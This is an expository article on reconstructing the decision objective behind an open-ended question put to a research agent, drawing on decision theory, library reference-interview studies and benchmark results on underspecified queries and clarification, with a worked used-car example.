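# Objective-function reconstruction: working out the decision objective behind an open-ended question

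## The question asked and the objective behind it

Objective-function reconstruction is the task of working out what a person wants to achieve by asking an open-ended question, and then answering with that aim in view. For example, a user might ask an AI system, "What is the most fuel-efficient used car I can buy for under $15,000?" People seldom want fuel efficiency for its own sake. This user may want the lowest cost of driving, in which case fuel is one of several expenses, or the lowest emissions, in which case the type of fuel matters as well as the amount. If the system simply picks the car with the best fuel economy from a table, that car may suit both aims, one of them or neither.

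A *research agent* is an AI system that searches, reads and reasons over many steps and returns a cited report. The *literal question* is the user's exact wording. An *objective* is something the user wants more or less of as a result of the decision, such as money spent or carbon dioxide emitted. A *criterion* is a measure for comparing options on a single objective, such as dollars per year. A *constraint* is a condition an option must meet to be considered. The *restated objective* is the agent's written version of what the user is trying to achieve, such as "spend as little as possible per year on driving, with a used car that costs less than $15,000". The car question contains two constraints (used, under $15,000) and one criterion (fuel efficiency), but it doesn't state the objective.

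An objective function is a rule that scores each option by how well it serves the user's objectives. Reconstructing one means recovering that rule from what the user said. Most of the research on this goes by other names: intent clarification, query underspecification, question negotiation, preference elicitation and the XY problem.

### What makes an answer useful

A decision problem consists of the options open to a person, the facts the person is unsure of, and what the person cares about. The linguist van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, writes this as a triple ⟨P, U, A⟩. A is the set of actions the person could take. P is a probability function over "worlds", the different ways the facts might turn out. U is a utility function, which gives each action a number in each world, higher when the person prefers the outcome. To find the expected utility of an action,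 one multiplies its utility in each world by the probability of that world and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

The best choice is the action with the highest total. Van Rooy's illustration has three equally likely worlds and three actions.

| Action | Utility in world u | Utility in world v | Utility in world w |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ | −2 | 7 | 4 |
| a₃ | 0 | 1 | 4 |

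The expected utilities are 2, 3 and 5/3, so someone who must choose now takes a₂. If this person first learns that the true world is u, they switch to a₁, which yields 4 there instead of −2, so the answer is worth 6. Statisticians call this the value of sample information. It is the expected utility, given the answer, of the best action minus that of the action the person would have taken without the answer. Learning that the world is v or w has a value of zero on this measure, because a₂ is still a best choice in both.

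The value of a question is then the average value of its possible answers, with each answer counted according to its probability. On these numbers "Which world is it?" comes to 2. So does the cruder question "Is it u?", and van Rooy's rule for such a tie is to prefer the cruder question, since the extra detail cannot improve the choice. If no answer to a question would change what the person does, the question is worth nothing. (Van Rooy also defines a measure that credits an answer for making someone surer of a choice already made. Over all the answers to a question, the two measures average out the same.)

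In ordinary conversation, too, a good answer depends on what the asker is trying to decide. "In Amsterdam" is a good answer to "Where do you live?" if the asker's choice depends only on the city, but a poor one if it depends on the district. Someone deciding whether to walk to the station or the palace to buy an Italian newspaper needs to know of only one place that sells them. A complete list of newsagents would answer the literal question more fully without being any more useful.

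In the car example, A is the set of used cars under $15,000, and P covers what the user does not know about fuel consumption, fuel prices and repairs. A research agent can list the cars and look up the facts. It cannot look up U, which is a fact about the user that no website has, but U determines which other facts are worth looking up. For example, a poor repair record counts heavily against a car for a user who wants to spend less, but hardly at all for one who wants to reduce emissions.

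Van Rooy assumes that the person answering already knows the decision problem, and that the question lies fairly close to the decision. A research agent cannot rely on either assumption. Later work relaxes the first. Benz (2004), in *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers*, treats asking and answering as a single decision problem for two people who want the same outcome. In the model of *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025), the answerer reasons backwards from the choice of question to the decision that probably prompted it. Waiters often do this, for example when they offer iced coffee to a customer who asks for iced tea they don't have. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023) uses this kind of exchange in its experiments. On the second assumption, Van Rooy notes that an answer might resolve someone's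 decision without addressing the question at all, but sets such cases aside. They are not rare, and they are the hardest cases for an agent that has to recover objectives.

### Why people ask for something other than what they need

Librarians faced this problem long before research agents existed. For *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, Taylor (1968) recorded 60- to 90-minute interviews with special librarians and information specialists who answered technical questions for engineers and scientists. Taylor asked how they found out what an inquirer wanted, and used their accounts to distinguish four levels of information need. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction, perhaps impossible to put into words. The conscious need is a rambling mental description of an area of indecision. The formalized need is a rational statement of the question. The compromised need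 is the question as the inquirer finally puts it to the library, recast to fit what the inquirer thinks the files can provide.

The car question looks like a compromised need. The user may have started out uneasy about money, then thought in a muddled way about an ageing car and a long commute, and then reached something like "How do I spend less on getting to work?" Car listings can be sorted by price and fuel economy but not by the cost of getting to work, so the user asked for something that could be found in the listings.

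In Taylor's account, a skilled librarian works back with the inquirer from the compromised need to the formalized one, and sometimes to the conscious one, before planning any search. To do this, librarians collect five kinds of information, which Taylor calls filters: the subject, the inquirer's objective and motivation, the inquirer's background, how the inquiry relates to the way the files are organized, and what sort of answer the inquirer will accept. Taylor judges the objective "probably the most critical". One inquirer's request for an address from a directory grew into a search on molds. Another wanted to verify that a certain place existed, and turned out to need information on rat repellents. Taylor observes that people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it, which is a good reason to ask about the purpose before asking for a more precise question.

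Taylor distinguishes a command from a question. Someone who gives a command has already assumed that a particular item will satisfy the need, and the system fetches it. A question in Taylor's sense describes an area of doubt and stays open to negotiation. A research agent that answers the car question with only a ranking by fuel economy is treating it as a command.

All of this rests on what experienced practitioners remembered and believed. Taylor says that no quantitative data on the process existed. The librarians strongly believed that people rarely ask at first for what they want, but they also thought the library was almost the last place people turn to, so they may never have seen the easy questions. We therefore can't use their impressions to estimate how often users of a research agent ask for the wrong thing.

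Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, used a similar idea to argue against existing search systems, which looked for the document that most closely matched the request. That method makes sense only if users can specify what they need, and Belkin and colleagues thought that in general they cannot. People use a search system because they have a problem and notice that they do not know enough to solve it, which the paper calls an "anomalous state of knowledge". They would often need the missing knowledge to say precisely what would fill the gap. Also, a request describes what someone does not know, while a document sets out what its author does know, so there is little reason to expect the best document to resemble the request.

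Their remedy was to have users describe the problem and let the system work from that description. In a design study with 35 subjects, they concluded that ordinary matching would suit only two. They based this on their own intuitive judgement of which method fitted which subject, not on a comparison of search results.

The argument is useful to a research agent because it suggests that users can often state their objective more easily than the information that would serve it. A car buyer may not know that depreciation matters, and so cannot ask about it, but does know that money is tight. This does not always hold. Belkin and colleagues expected people's view of their own problem to shift with each exchange, and a restated objective can go out of date in the same way.

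In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed three junior researchers using a research agent for two weeks. When a researcher reworded a query after seeing an answer, they compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 such pairs, the final query had information that the first one lacked. Limits of scope were missing in 45% of the 176, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer, such as the criteria for judging it, in 33%. Every pair came from a user who had felt the need to rephrase, so the figures describe the gaps in queries that had gone wrong but don't measure how many queries go wrong.

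### What a misreading costs in a long run

In chat, the user sees a wrong answer within seconds and corrects the misreading. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a research run that may involve half an hour of browsing and reading. OpenAI's *Search and deep research* gives a range of 5 to 30 minutes for its own product. *IntentRL* describes an "autonomy-interaction dilemma", in which a research agent is attractive because it works alone for a long time, but may spend all of that time on the wrong report if the request was ambiguous.

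Misreading the objective may do more harm than the lost half-hour, because each step of a run depends on the ones before it. The plan determines the searches, early results shape later searches, and the report draws on whatever the agent has collected by then. If the agent reads the car question as a question about emissions when the user cares about money, it will gather emissions ratings and never look at insurance or repairs. When the user objects, the agent cannot just re-rank its list, because it lacks the facts it needs for the new ranking.

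*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes early departures from the user's intent spreading in this way through planning, search and synthesis. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents 211 multi-step search tasks with deliberately added ambiguities. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the stronger models tested, passed 57.0% of the intermediate checkpoints but answered only 39.8% of the tasks correctly. The paper attributes this gap to unresolved ambiguity. Some gap would appear in any multi-step task, even without ambiguity, because one failed step is enough to make the final answer wrong. An early misreading does so much harm for the same reason.

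A misdirected report can also look sound. Wen and colleagues stripped details from benchmark queries and compared the reports that agents wrote for the full and stripped versions. The reports on stripped queries covered less of what the full query had asked for, most clearly when scope or technical terms were missing, but the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. A user who checks the sources will therefore find nothing wrong, and may notice the mismatch only after reading a long report, then have to work out what went wrong, rephrase the request and run it again. However, removing the user's stated preferences, the category closest to an objective, did less damage than removing scope or terminology, and the damage was often not statistically significant. This may mean that preferences matter less, or that a grading scheme built around coverage barely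 penalizes a report that ranks the options by the wrong standard.

According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the agent may ask clarifying questions before it starts, and the user can edit the research plan and interrupt the run to change its focus. A user who spots a misreading can therefore correct it. But a plan that reads "compare the fuel economy of used cars under $15,000" will look right to someone who asked for exactly that. Questions during the run don't always help either. When Feng and colleagues let seven models question a simulated user during 100 research tasks, the final report came closer to the target in 74.4% of cases and moved further from it in 19.9%.

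### Complete, incomplete and misdirected questions

The same sentence about the car can be complete, incomplete or misdirected, depending on who typed it.

The question is complete if the user is settling a bet or compiling a list of economical cars for a newspaper. Then the top line of the table is the answer, and a paragraph on insurance would be a distraction. A vague question can also be complete for practical purposes. If the same car is both the cheapest to run and the lowest in emissions, then by van Rooy's rule it is not worth asking which of the two the user cares about, because the answer would not change the choice.

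The question is incomplete if the user does care about fuel consumption but has left out something the agent needs to know, such as having three children to fit in the back or commuting entirely in city traffic. Researchers call such a question an underspecified query and the unstated requirement a latent intent. Luo and colleagues give the example of a product manager who asks for a report about deep research agents but cares only about closed-source products. Without that detail, the agent might write about technical methods. With it, the agent can narrow the answer without replacing the original question.

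A question about the most fuel-efficient car is misdirected if the user wants to spend less on driving and that car would not achieve this. Programmers know one version of this as the XY problem, in which someone asks about an attempted solution without mentioning the real problem. Asking about child seats and city traffic would help an agent fit its answer to the question, but the answer would still not serve the user. In terms of the decision problem, either the question's criterion ranks the cars differently from the user's utility function, or the set of options excludes the best one, which might be to keep the present car.

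Human experts distinguish incomplete questions from misdirected ones in much the same way. For *Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe*, Freeman, Ruparel and Vardoulakis (2025) interviewed 26 people who answer the public's questions for a living, including physicians, attorneys and librarians. They found that these experts took some questions at face value and reshaped others before answering. A hotel concierge who hears "What's the best restaurant on the Las Vegas strip?" asks what kind of food the guest would like, but not why the guest wants to eat in a restaurant.

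## Deciding whether a question should be restated

Before planning any searches, a research agent has to decide whether to take the question at face value, fill in missing details, broaden the question or replace it. If it takes every question at face value, it will sometimes spend half an hour ranking cars by the wrong measure, but if it doubts every question, it will ask unnecessary questions of users who only wanted an answer to what they asked.

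Studies of academic libraries give a rough idea of how often a literal answer falls short. *The Performance of Professionals and Nonprofessionals in the Reference Interview* (Halldorsson and Murfin, 1977) cites two. In one, 25% of questions were indirect in some respect, and in the other, 21% did not represent what the patron needed. People who use research agents may differ from library patrons of fifty years ago, but if the rates are at all similar, an agent should answer most questions directly.

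### How experts tell questions apart

The experts Freeman and colleagues interviewed had three ways of handling a question they could not simply answer, which the paper calls "zoom in", "zoom out" and "reframe".

Experts narrow a question that is too broad, as the hotel concierge does by asking what kind of food the guest wants. The guest's question is sound and only lacks details.

They broaden a question when it is too narrow. An imprisoned client asked one attorney about the chances of winning a retrial. The attorney worried that the client was thinking only about winning, when a new trial could also bring a longer sentence. The attorney explained the risks and suggested that the more important question was whether the client was willing to take them.

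People answering a question reframe it when it hides the need behind it, so that different motives would call for different answers. A patient asked a diabetes nurse, "Will I need insulin forever?" The patient might have been afraid of needles, or worried about side effects or the cost. The nurse asked what had prompted the question and learned that the patient was mainly worried about losing eligibility for a weight-loss drug. They went on to talk about weight loss.

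A research agent can learn enough about the subject by searching to zoom out, and can then put the broader view in its report without asking the user anything. But to reframe, it needs to know something about the user that no search will turn up.

The order of clarifying questions also matters, because an agent that starts with the details may collect them for a question it then discards. A beauty store employee told Freeman and colleagues that customers often ask, "How do I get good skin?" The employee first asks what they dislike about their skin. If the answer is sun spots, the next question might be whether the customer wants to fade them or cover them with makeup.

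The interviews record how experts describe their own work, not how reliably they spot a question that needs reshaping. Halldorsson and Murfin measured this on a small scale. They sent investigators posing as patrons to two university libraries, one with professional librarians at the reference desk and one with nonprofessional staff. Some questions hid a specific need behind a broad subject, such as "Where are your literature books?" The professionals probed further on 10 of 11 such questions and the nonprofessionals on 8. Other questions named a type of source that was probably wrong, such as an almanac of literature. The professionals probed further on 9 of 10 of these and the nonprofessionals on only 5. The nonprofessionals tended to lead the patron to the catalogue and look up "literature-almanacs".

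Halldorsson and Murfin suggest that the second sort of question is harder to see through because it looks like an effective way to find something. Someone who asks where to find the literature books clearly doesn't know the library, but someone who asks for a particular kind of reference work seems to have a plan. So does someone who asks the car question. The comparison is weak evidence about training, since each group worked in a different library and the investigators deliberately acted confused. But it suggests that an agent should not treat a precise question as a sign that the user has asked for the right thing.

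### What a report loses when details are missing

The evidence on missing details is better because researchers can remove a detail from a question and observe the effect. Wen and colleagues did this for the three kinds of information their junior researchers had most often left out: scope, terminology and preferences. They took complete questions from three benchmarks of open-ended research questions, had a language model remove or blur each kind of detail, and checked the results by hand. They also made a version of each question with all three kinds of detail removed.

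Three agents answered both the complete and the stripped questions. DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi DeepResearch are fairly small models trained specifically for deep research. The third was GPT-5.4, a general model, using DR Tulu's tools. Another model graded each report against the original question's requirements, so an excellent report on a different question would still score badly. The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

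| Benchmark | Agent | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | No terminology | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu-8B | 0.791 | 0.694 | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.294 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 0.496 | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.215 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 0.840 | 0.763 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.334 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu-8B | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.431 | 0.438 | 0.308 |
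| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.524 | 0.495 | 0.489 | 0.496 | 0.377 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi | 0.438 | 0.414 | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.207 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu-8B | 0.457 | 0.441 | 0.407 | 0.358 | 0.258 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.391 | 0.387 | 0.359 | 0.325 | 0.214 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 0.431 | 0.423 | 0.390 | 0.350 | 0.259 |

Removing everything cut the score by between 26% and 65%. Losing only scope or terminology usually did significant damage, though less consistently on ScholarQA-Bench. (Not every question contained every kind of detail, so the columns cover different sets of questions and only large differences between them mean much.)

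Removing details affected the citations much less. With every detail removed, the share of cited documents that supported their claims went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, neither a significant change. This part of the test excluded Tongyi because its reports do not include explicit citations.

One question asked about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another question asked about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema. Without the words "moderate-to-severe", the agent still discussed severe disease and kept its perfect score. A missing detail therefore matters only if the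 agent would otherwise guess wrong, which is a reason not to ask about every missing detail.

To see where the guesses came from, Wen and colleagues traced each word of the agents' search queries to the user's question, earlier searches or documents already retrieved. When they removed details from the question, fewer search terms came from it, and in most cases more came from none of these sources. They take this as a sign that the agents were relying on assumptions learned in training. Some of the shift would happen anyway, because a shorter question has fewer words to reuse, but other changes also fit their explanation. With fully stripped questions, the agents jumped between aspects of the topic more often and narrowed their searches less. They also retrieved more new documents, but did not use those documents more in later searches.

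Removing preferences had no significant effect on where the search terms came from. This may mean that agents pay little attention to preferences while searching, even when the user states them. If so, that's a problem for anyone trying to serve the user's objective, since preferences include the criteria the user will use to judge the answer.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined missing goals, context and constraints separately. The researchers adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, and ran five models on them with four sets of supporting software. When the goal was ambiguous or missing, the agents' task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the context was unclear, agents used far more text without succeeding more often. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance with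 those constraints by 73.0 points.

Part of that last drop was unavoidable, since nobody can reliably follow a rule they haven't heard. But it shows why unstated constraints are easy to miss. An agent that is missing a constraint can still finish the job, so it has no reason to suspect a problem, whereas it tends to get stuck without a goal. For example, a car buyer who forgets to say they can't drive a manual will get a complete, confidently worded report that recommends manual cars.

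### Whether agents notice the gap

Wen and colleagues also sorted the agents' responses to stripped questions into three categories. In an Ask response, the agent asks the user a question instead of answering. In an Assume response, it recognizes that something is missing, states one or more assumptions and answers on that basis. In an Unaware response, it answers without explicitly showing that it noticed a gap. A language model did most of the sorting, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 192 responses.

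Unaware responses were the most common for every agent. With every detail removed, they made up 74% to 93% of responses on ResearchQA and 48% to 80% on DeepResearch Bench. On these questions, GPT-5.4 asked the user a question in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents did so in at most 2%. When only preferences were missing, no agent asked in more than about 2% of runs on any benchmark.

In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption (Assume) lost more quality than reports that didn't (Unaware), even though noticing a problem is usually the first step to solving it. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps agents fail to notice may be mild ones, where a plausible guess is good enough. The gaps they do notice may leave real doubt about what the user meant.

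If that is right, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of stating assumptions. The agents chose when to state an assumption, and they may have done so mainly on questions where any answer would have scored badly. The two groups also contained different mixes of agents and benchmarks. For example, DR Tulu stated an assumption for about half of the fully stripped DeepResearch Bench questions, but for only 13% of those from ResearchQA.

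A fair test would give the same agent the same question twice, requiring it to state its assumption in one run and leave it unstated in the other. Even then, a rubric for the report's coverage would miss the main benefit of stating the assumption, which is that a reader who sees "I have assumed that you want to reduce emissions" can correct it immediately if it is wrong.

An agent might also recognize a gap without mentioning it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?" (several films have an Annie). The models had to answer the questions in one test and judge whether each was ambiguous in another. GPT-4.1 judged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, but asked for clarification on just 0.3% when it had to answer them. None of the ten models asked for clarification on more than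 5% of the ambiguous questions.

Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards answers people rate as helpful, which may teach models not to express uncertainty. The prompts also differed, since one defined ambiguity and asked whether it was present, while the other asked for an answer. The models' ability to recognise ambiguity was limited too. GPT-4.1 also classified 52% of the unambiguous questions as ambiguous, so its judgement was better than chance but would lead to many needless clarifying questions. GPT-4 rarely classified a clear question as ambiguous, but it detected only 15% of the ambiguous ones.

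Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate, but made most of the models even less likely to ask for clarification. GPT-4o's rate of recognizing ambiguous questions also fell from 80.3% to 62.4%. The passages seem to have signaled that the question had an answer. This is a particular concern for research agents, which spend most of a run reading passages that seem to answer the question.

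The models in that study are old, but newer ones still rarely ask. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who put each task in their own words and answered the agent's questions. On average, agents met 68.9% of a task's requirements when given the original instructions, but only 44.1% when given a simulated user's version. They asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

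Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to recover the loss. An agent must also choose what to ask and then do the work correctly. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got a requirement wrong.

These results favour making triage a separate step, because a model is unlikely to question a request while answering it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), for example, a separate model reads the conversation and outputs either "NO" or one short question about what the user intends. Its instructions forbid questions about anything the agent could look up with its tools. But if models flag half of all clear questions, a separate step also needs a way to ignore gaps that don't matter. The most direct test is whether filling the gap would change the answer.

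### When to stop searching and ask

An agent that finds a gap can often fill it by searching, but only the user can fill some gaps. Tao and colleagues designed their benchmark, DiscoBench, around this distinction. They started with questions that take several steps to answer and divided each into checkpoints. At some checkpoints, they replaced an identifying detail with a vaguer one. For instance, one question originally included the name of the prize a video game had won. They replaced this with "won an award", a description that fit two games from the same company.

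At each checkpoint the agent can search, ask or answer. If it asks about the right ambiguity, a simulated user supplies a clue, such as the name of the prize. The 463 ambiguities are of four types:

- In 176, several people, works or organizations fit the same description.
- In 125, the question contains a factual error, such as a made-up nickname for the Netherlands.
- In 109, the answer depends on a date or version that the question does not give.
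- In 53, the question could refer to more than one standard or ranking. For example, one asks about the "top three" beer festivals, which might mean the top three in the world or in China.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 81.0% of the questions correctly without the ambiguities, but only 40.8% with them. The agents had instructions to ask whenever their searches did not identify a single answer, but they often guessed instead. A further reminder that questions might be ambiguous raised average accuracy across ten models only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

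Tao and colleagues then looked at what nine models did at 146 ambiguous checkpoints that all of them had reached. On average, models passed 56.5% of the time when they guessed after three or fewer searches, 51.9% when they guessed after more than three, and 93.4% when they searched and then asked the user. Eight of the nine models did worse when they guessed after more than three searches than when they guessed sooner.

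This does not show that the extra searches did harm. The models probably searched more at the harder checkpoints, which would lower their pass rate however much they searched. The gap is also small, and three of the nine comparisons include a group of fewer than 30 runs. Even so, more searching might not help. If two games won awards, a longer search will find more evidence about both but won't show which one the user has in mind.

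An agent with a real user should expect a smaller gain from asking than the jump from about 50% to 93%. The designers kept only ambiguities that a single clue could resolve, and the simulated user always had the clue. Real users may be unsure themselves or misunderstand the question.

The models also detected some types of ambiguity more easily than others. Factual errors were often the easiest, probably because the search results contradict them. Missing criteria were harder because a search produces a reasonable answer under either reading. An unstated objective is likely to be at least as hard to detect. An agent that looks up the most fuel-efficient used car will find one, and nothing in the results will suggest that the user really cares about total cost. DiscoBench leaves out ambiguity about personal preferences, so it doesn't measure how often agents would detect an unstated objective.

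There is some evidence that real people like being asked for details. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed a health question of their own with two chatbots in random order. One was Google's ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version the researchers had trained to ask about the user's circumstances. In a direct comparison, participants found the second more helpful, better tailored to their situation and better at understanding their goal. They had no clear preference on efficiency or on which they would use next time.

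The second chatbot also showed its best answer so far beside its questions, and this layout may explain part of the result. The ratings do not measure whether people ended up with more accurate information. The study covers only zooming in, and Sayres and colleagues leave zooming out and reframing to future work.

### A triage procedure

An agent can combine these findings into a short routine to run before committing to a research plan. Some steps have much stronger evidence than others.

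1. Think of the likely reasons for asking the question, and consider whether they would lead to different answers. A quick search may help here. If the answer would be the same either way, there is no need to ask. This step rests on van Rooy's theory, and none of the experiments above tests it.

2. If different reasons would lead to different answers, find out which one applies before collecting details. The conversation may already contain a clue. If not, ask what prompted the question. Interviews with experts support this step, but there is no direct test of it with research agents. It also won't catch every mistaken suggestion from a user, because people can be wrong about what will serve their own goal.

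3. Check whether the question is too narrow or takes something false for granted. If so, include the wider view in the report. The evidence for this also comes from interviews, although DiscoBench suggests that agents notice false facts more easily than missing criteria.

4. Look for missing scope, terminology, preferences and constraints. Experiments with research agents show that missing scope and terminology do real damage. The evidence on preferences is weaker, and the evidence on constraints comes from a different kind of task.

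5. Search for anything that could be looked up, and ask the user when several possibilities remain that only the user can choose between. DiscoBench supports this, with simulated users and mostly factual ambiguities.

6. If the user is unavailable or the gap seems minor, state the assumption prominently and continue. This gives the reader a chance to correct a misreading, but no study described here shows whether it makes the report itself better or worse.

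## Writing the objective so that options can be compared

"Spend as little as possible on driving" is a reasonable way to restate a user's objective, but it is too vague for a research agent to use to rank two cars. One may cost more to buy and less to run, and which is cheaper overall depends on how far the user will drive. The agent needs to write the objective precisely enough that two people with the same facts would rank the cars in the same order.

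### The parts of a written objective

Decision analysis, the study of how to help people make difficult choices, has a standard procedure for comparing options. In *Multiattribute value elicitation*, Morton (2017) names the decision makers, the options and the criteria before scoring anything. Morton calls it "a hopeless undertaking" to ask people for scores and weights while the problem is still poorly specified. The table applies this procedure to the car question and adds a time horizon.

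| Part | What it records | Car example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision maker | Who has the power to choose | The user |
| Options | What the decision maker could do | Buy one of the used cars on sale nearby, or keep the present car |
| Objective | What the decision maker wants more or less of | Less money spent on driving |
| Criterion | How to measure the options on that objective | Price, fuel and repairs, minus resale value, in dollars |
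| Constraints | What an option must satisfy to be considered | Used, under $15,000 |
| Weights | How much of one objective the decision maker would give up for another | None needed, as there is only one objective |
| Time horizon | The period over which results count | The next 50,000 miles |

The decision maker may not be the person typing. Someone looking for a car for an elderly parent will describe their own preferences unless the agent asks whose choice it is.

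Morton advises including "do nothing" among the options and warns against comparing options of different kinds, such as a facility that delivers benefits for 5 years and one that delivers them for 100. The same problem arises with two cars if one has 30,000 miles left and the other has 150,000, so both have to be compared over the same horizon.

According to *DecisionFlow* (2025), language models often answer directly from the prompt without first setting out the options, their attributes and the constraints, so they use relevant information inconsistently.

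### Two cars compared

Suppose the agent has narrowed the search to two cars. The figures are invented and are based on 50,000 miles of driving with gasoline at $3.50 a gallon.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $14,500 | $9,000 |
| Fuel economy | 50 mpg | 35 mpg |
| Fuel | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Repairs | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| Resale value | $7,000 | $4,500 |
| **Net cost** | **$14,000** | **$13,000** |

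Car A is the answer to the literal question, since it burns 1,000 gallons and car B burns about 1,429. But car B costs $1,000 less overall. Car A saves $1,500 on fuel and $500 on repairs but loses $3,000 more in value before the user sells it.

Once the criterion is written down, the agent can also work out what would reverse the result. Car A becomes the cheaper car if gasoline costs more than about $5.83 a gallon. It also gains 3 cents on car B with every extra mile, so a user who drives much further might do better with car A. (The agent would have to look up repairs and resale values again for the longer distance.)

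### Means and ends

Fuel economy is misleading in this example because it is only a means to something else. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney built a method around the distinction between means and fundamental objectives. His *Value-Focused Thinking* defines a fundamental objective as one that is important to you in itself, and a means objective as one that is important only because it helps you achieve a fundamental one. For an oil pipeline, following safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which reduces accidents and so protects lives and the environment.

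Keeney makes a similar point about air pollution in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review). People who set pollution standards usually focus on parts per million of each pollutant. If asked, the people affected would say they care about health, visibility and jobs.

To get from means to ends, Keeney suggests asking of each item on the list, "Why do I care about this value". According to the blog post *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018), Clemen and Reilly's textbook has nearly the same question, "Why is that important?", and another for getting from ends to means, "How can this objective be achieved?"

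A user choosing a car might say that fuel economy matters because gasoline is expensive, and that the expense matters because driving takes up too much of the monthly budget. Asking "why" again would lead to something like a comfortable life, which depends on so much besides the car that nobody could rank cars by it. The chapter *Developing Objectives and Attributes* (2007) says that the fundamental objectives should define why the decision maker is interested in this particular decision, so for this user the questions can sensibly stop at the cost of driving.

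An agent can't tell means from ends by the wording alone. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of "increase my knowledge", which is a means for a student who only wants a higher salary and an end for one who enjoys learning. Likewise, a few drivers enjoy getting the most miles out of a gallon, so the literal question about fuel economy is already the right one for them.

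Keeney warns against scoring options on means objectives as well as fundamental ones, because that counts the same thing twice. In the car example, if the agent adds the fuel bill to a net cost that already includes it, car A comes to $17,500 and car B to $18,000, so car A wrongly appears cheaper. A comparison table with separate rows for total cost and fuel economy makes this mistake easy.

Means objectives still help people think of options. For example, "use less fuel" might suggest sharing the commute. For Keeney, the fundamental objectives determine which facts are worth looking up, as the utility function did in the earlier decision problem.

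Language models have had trouble with the distinction. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert had GPT-4o Mini write objectives for six organizational and policy decisions, such as how to prepare large buildings for evacuation. Decision analysts had already published objectives for all six. Simon and Siebert rated the model's lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties. The individual objectives were mostly clear and measurable, with median scores of 5 or more on those properties. But the lists as a whole scored 3 or less for completeness, avoiding redundancy and containing objectives that could be assessed separately. Eleven of the twelve lists had 20 objectives, and many of these were means. For automated driving, the model included "Minimize Response Time", which matters because of its effect on safety.

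A longer prompt explained the nine properties and told the model to leave out means objectives, but it raised only 15 of 54 scores, mostly by half a point, and lowered six. Combining step-by-step guidance with an expert critique of the first draft improved the lists more, and cut them to six objectives each in the two cases tested. The model was GPT-4o Mini, which is small and old, so current models may do better. An agent can still easily check its own list by asking "why does that matter?" about each entry and removing any entry whose answer is another entry on the list.

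### Objectives that people leave out

Even a user who answers every question honestly may give the agent an incomplete list of objectives. Bond and colleagues asked business students to write down all the objectives relevant to a decision, then to tick the ones that mattered to them on a master list of about 30. The students also marked which ticked objectives matched ones they had already written. The table gives the averages.

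| Decision | Students | Relevant objectives listed unaided | Relevant objectives recognized only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA program (full-time students) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA program (executive students) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, people left out more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. The internship students were making the decision at the time and had a week to think about it and consult others.

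The internship students rated the objectives they had missed almost as important as those they had listed, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 9. Among the executive students, 35% had not listed the objective they later ranked first.

A list of 30 plausible reasons may prompt people to tick some whose absence they would never have noticed. Bond and colleagues doubt this, since students rated the added objectives as important. They also included a made-up objective in the internship ratings, and it scored only 2.9. But that objective appeared only at the rating stage, so its low score shows that students rated carefully but doesn't tell us how carefully they ticked the list. On the other hand, students were generous in matching their own entries to the master list, which would make their original lists look more complete than they were.

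Bond and colleagues also describe Keeney's work with 12 executives at the disk-drive maker Seagate who were setting objectives for a new software company. Each had an interview of about an hour and could revise the resulting list. On average, an executive named 14 of the 39 specific objectives in the combined list, which the group later agreed represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the student studies, because executives can endorse a company's list without personally having had every item in mind.

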